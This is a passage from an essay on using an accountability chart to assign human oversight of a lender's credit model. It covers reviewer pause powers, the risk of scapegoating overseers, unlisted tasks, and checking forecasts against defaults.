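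A letter in a box on the chart, like a signature, does not prove that a check took place, so the record matters. If the reviewer's row has had no new counts for three months, the auditor should report the check as not done, whatever the chart shows.

Scapegoating is a more serious worry. Gaube and colleagues repeat Elish's warning about overseers who take the blame for a system's failure, and a chart could make this easier by giving managers a named person to blame.

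The six entries give some protection to anyone who receives an A without the evidence, time or power to do the task. That person can point to the empty entry and refuse the A in writing. The chief credit officer must then supply what is missing or take the A himself. If a failure follows, investigators can see who knew the check was impossible. Gilmore and Nelson describe managers who judged subordinates on tasks the subordinates never knew were theirs, and an agreed chart at least prevents that.

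An accountability chart can't protect a reviewer whose employer punishes her for using the powers it lists. The lender's board could check for this by asking how many pauses she has ordered, how many the chief credit officer ended early, and what happened to her afterwards. If she has ordered no pauses in five years, either the model is very good or she doesn't feel free to stop it. Planting an error would help the board tell which.

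The hardest objection to answer is that a chart covers only the tasks somebody thought to list. Smith and Erwin name missing actions among the common faults. The lender's chart, for example, has no row that makes anyone responsible for sending the default records from collections to the output reviewer, and it has no column for collections.

Testing the chart against known failures can uncover some of these gaps. The lender could ask who on its chart would have caught the missing sales tax at the insurer, the wrong fee limit at Wells Fargo or the unapproved pricing program at JPMorgan. It could also follow one loan from application to final payment, asking at each step who relies on the previous step. Anyone who finds an unlisted task should be able to report it to the chief credit officer, who has a week to assign it.

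Some tasks will still be missing from the chart. Comparing forecasts with defaults is the best protection against these omissions, because it can reveal that the predictions are wrong even when nobody anticipated the cause. If the lender has time to complete only one row properly, it should be the row for this comparison.
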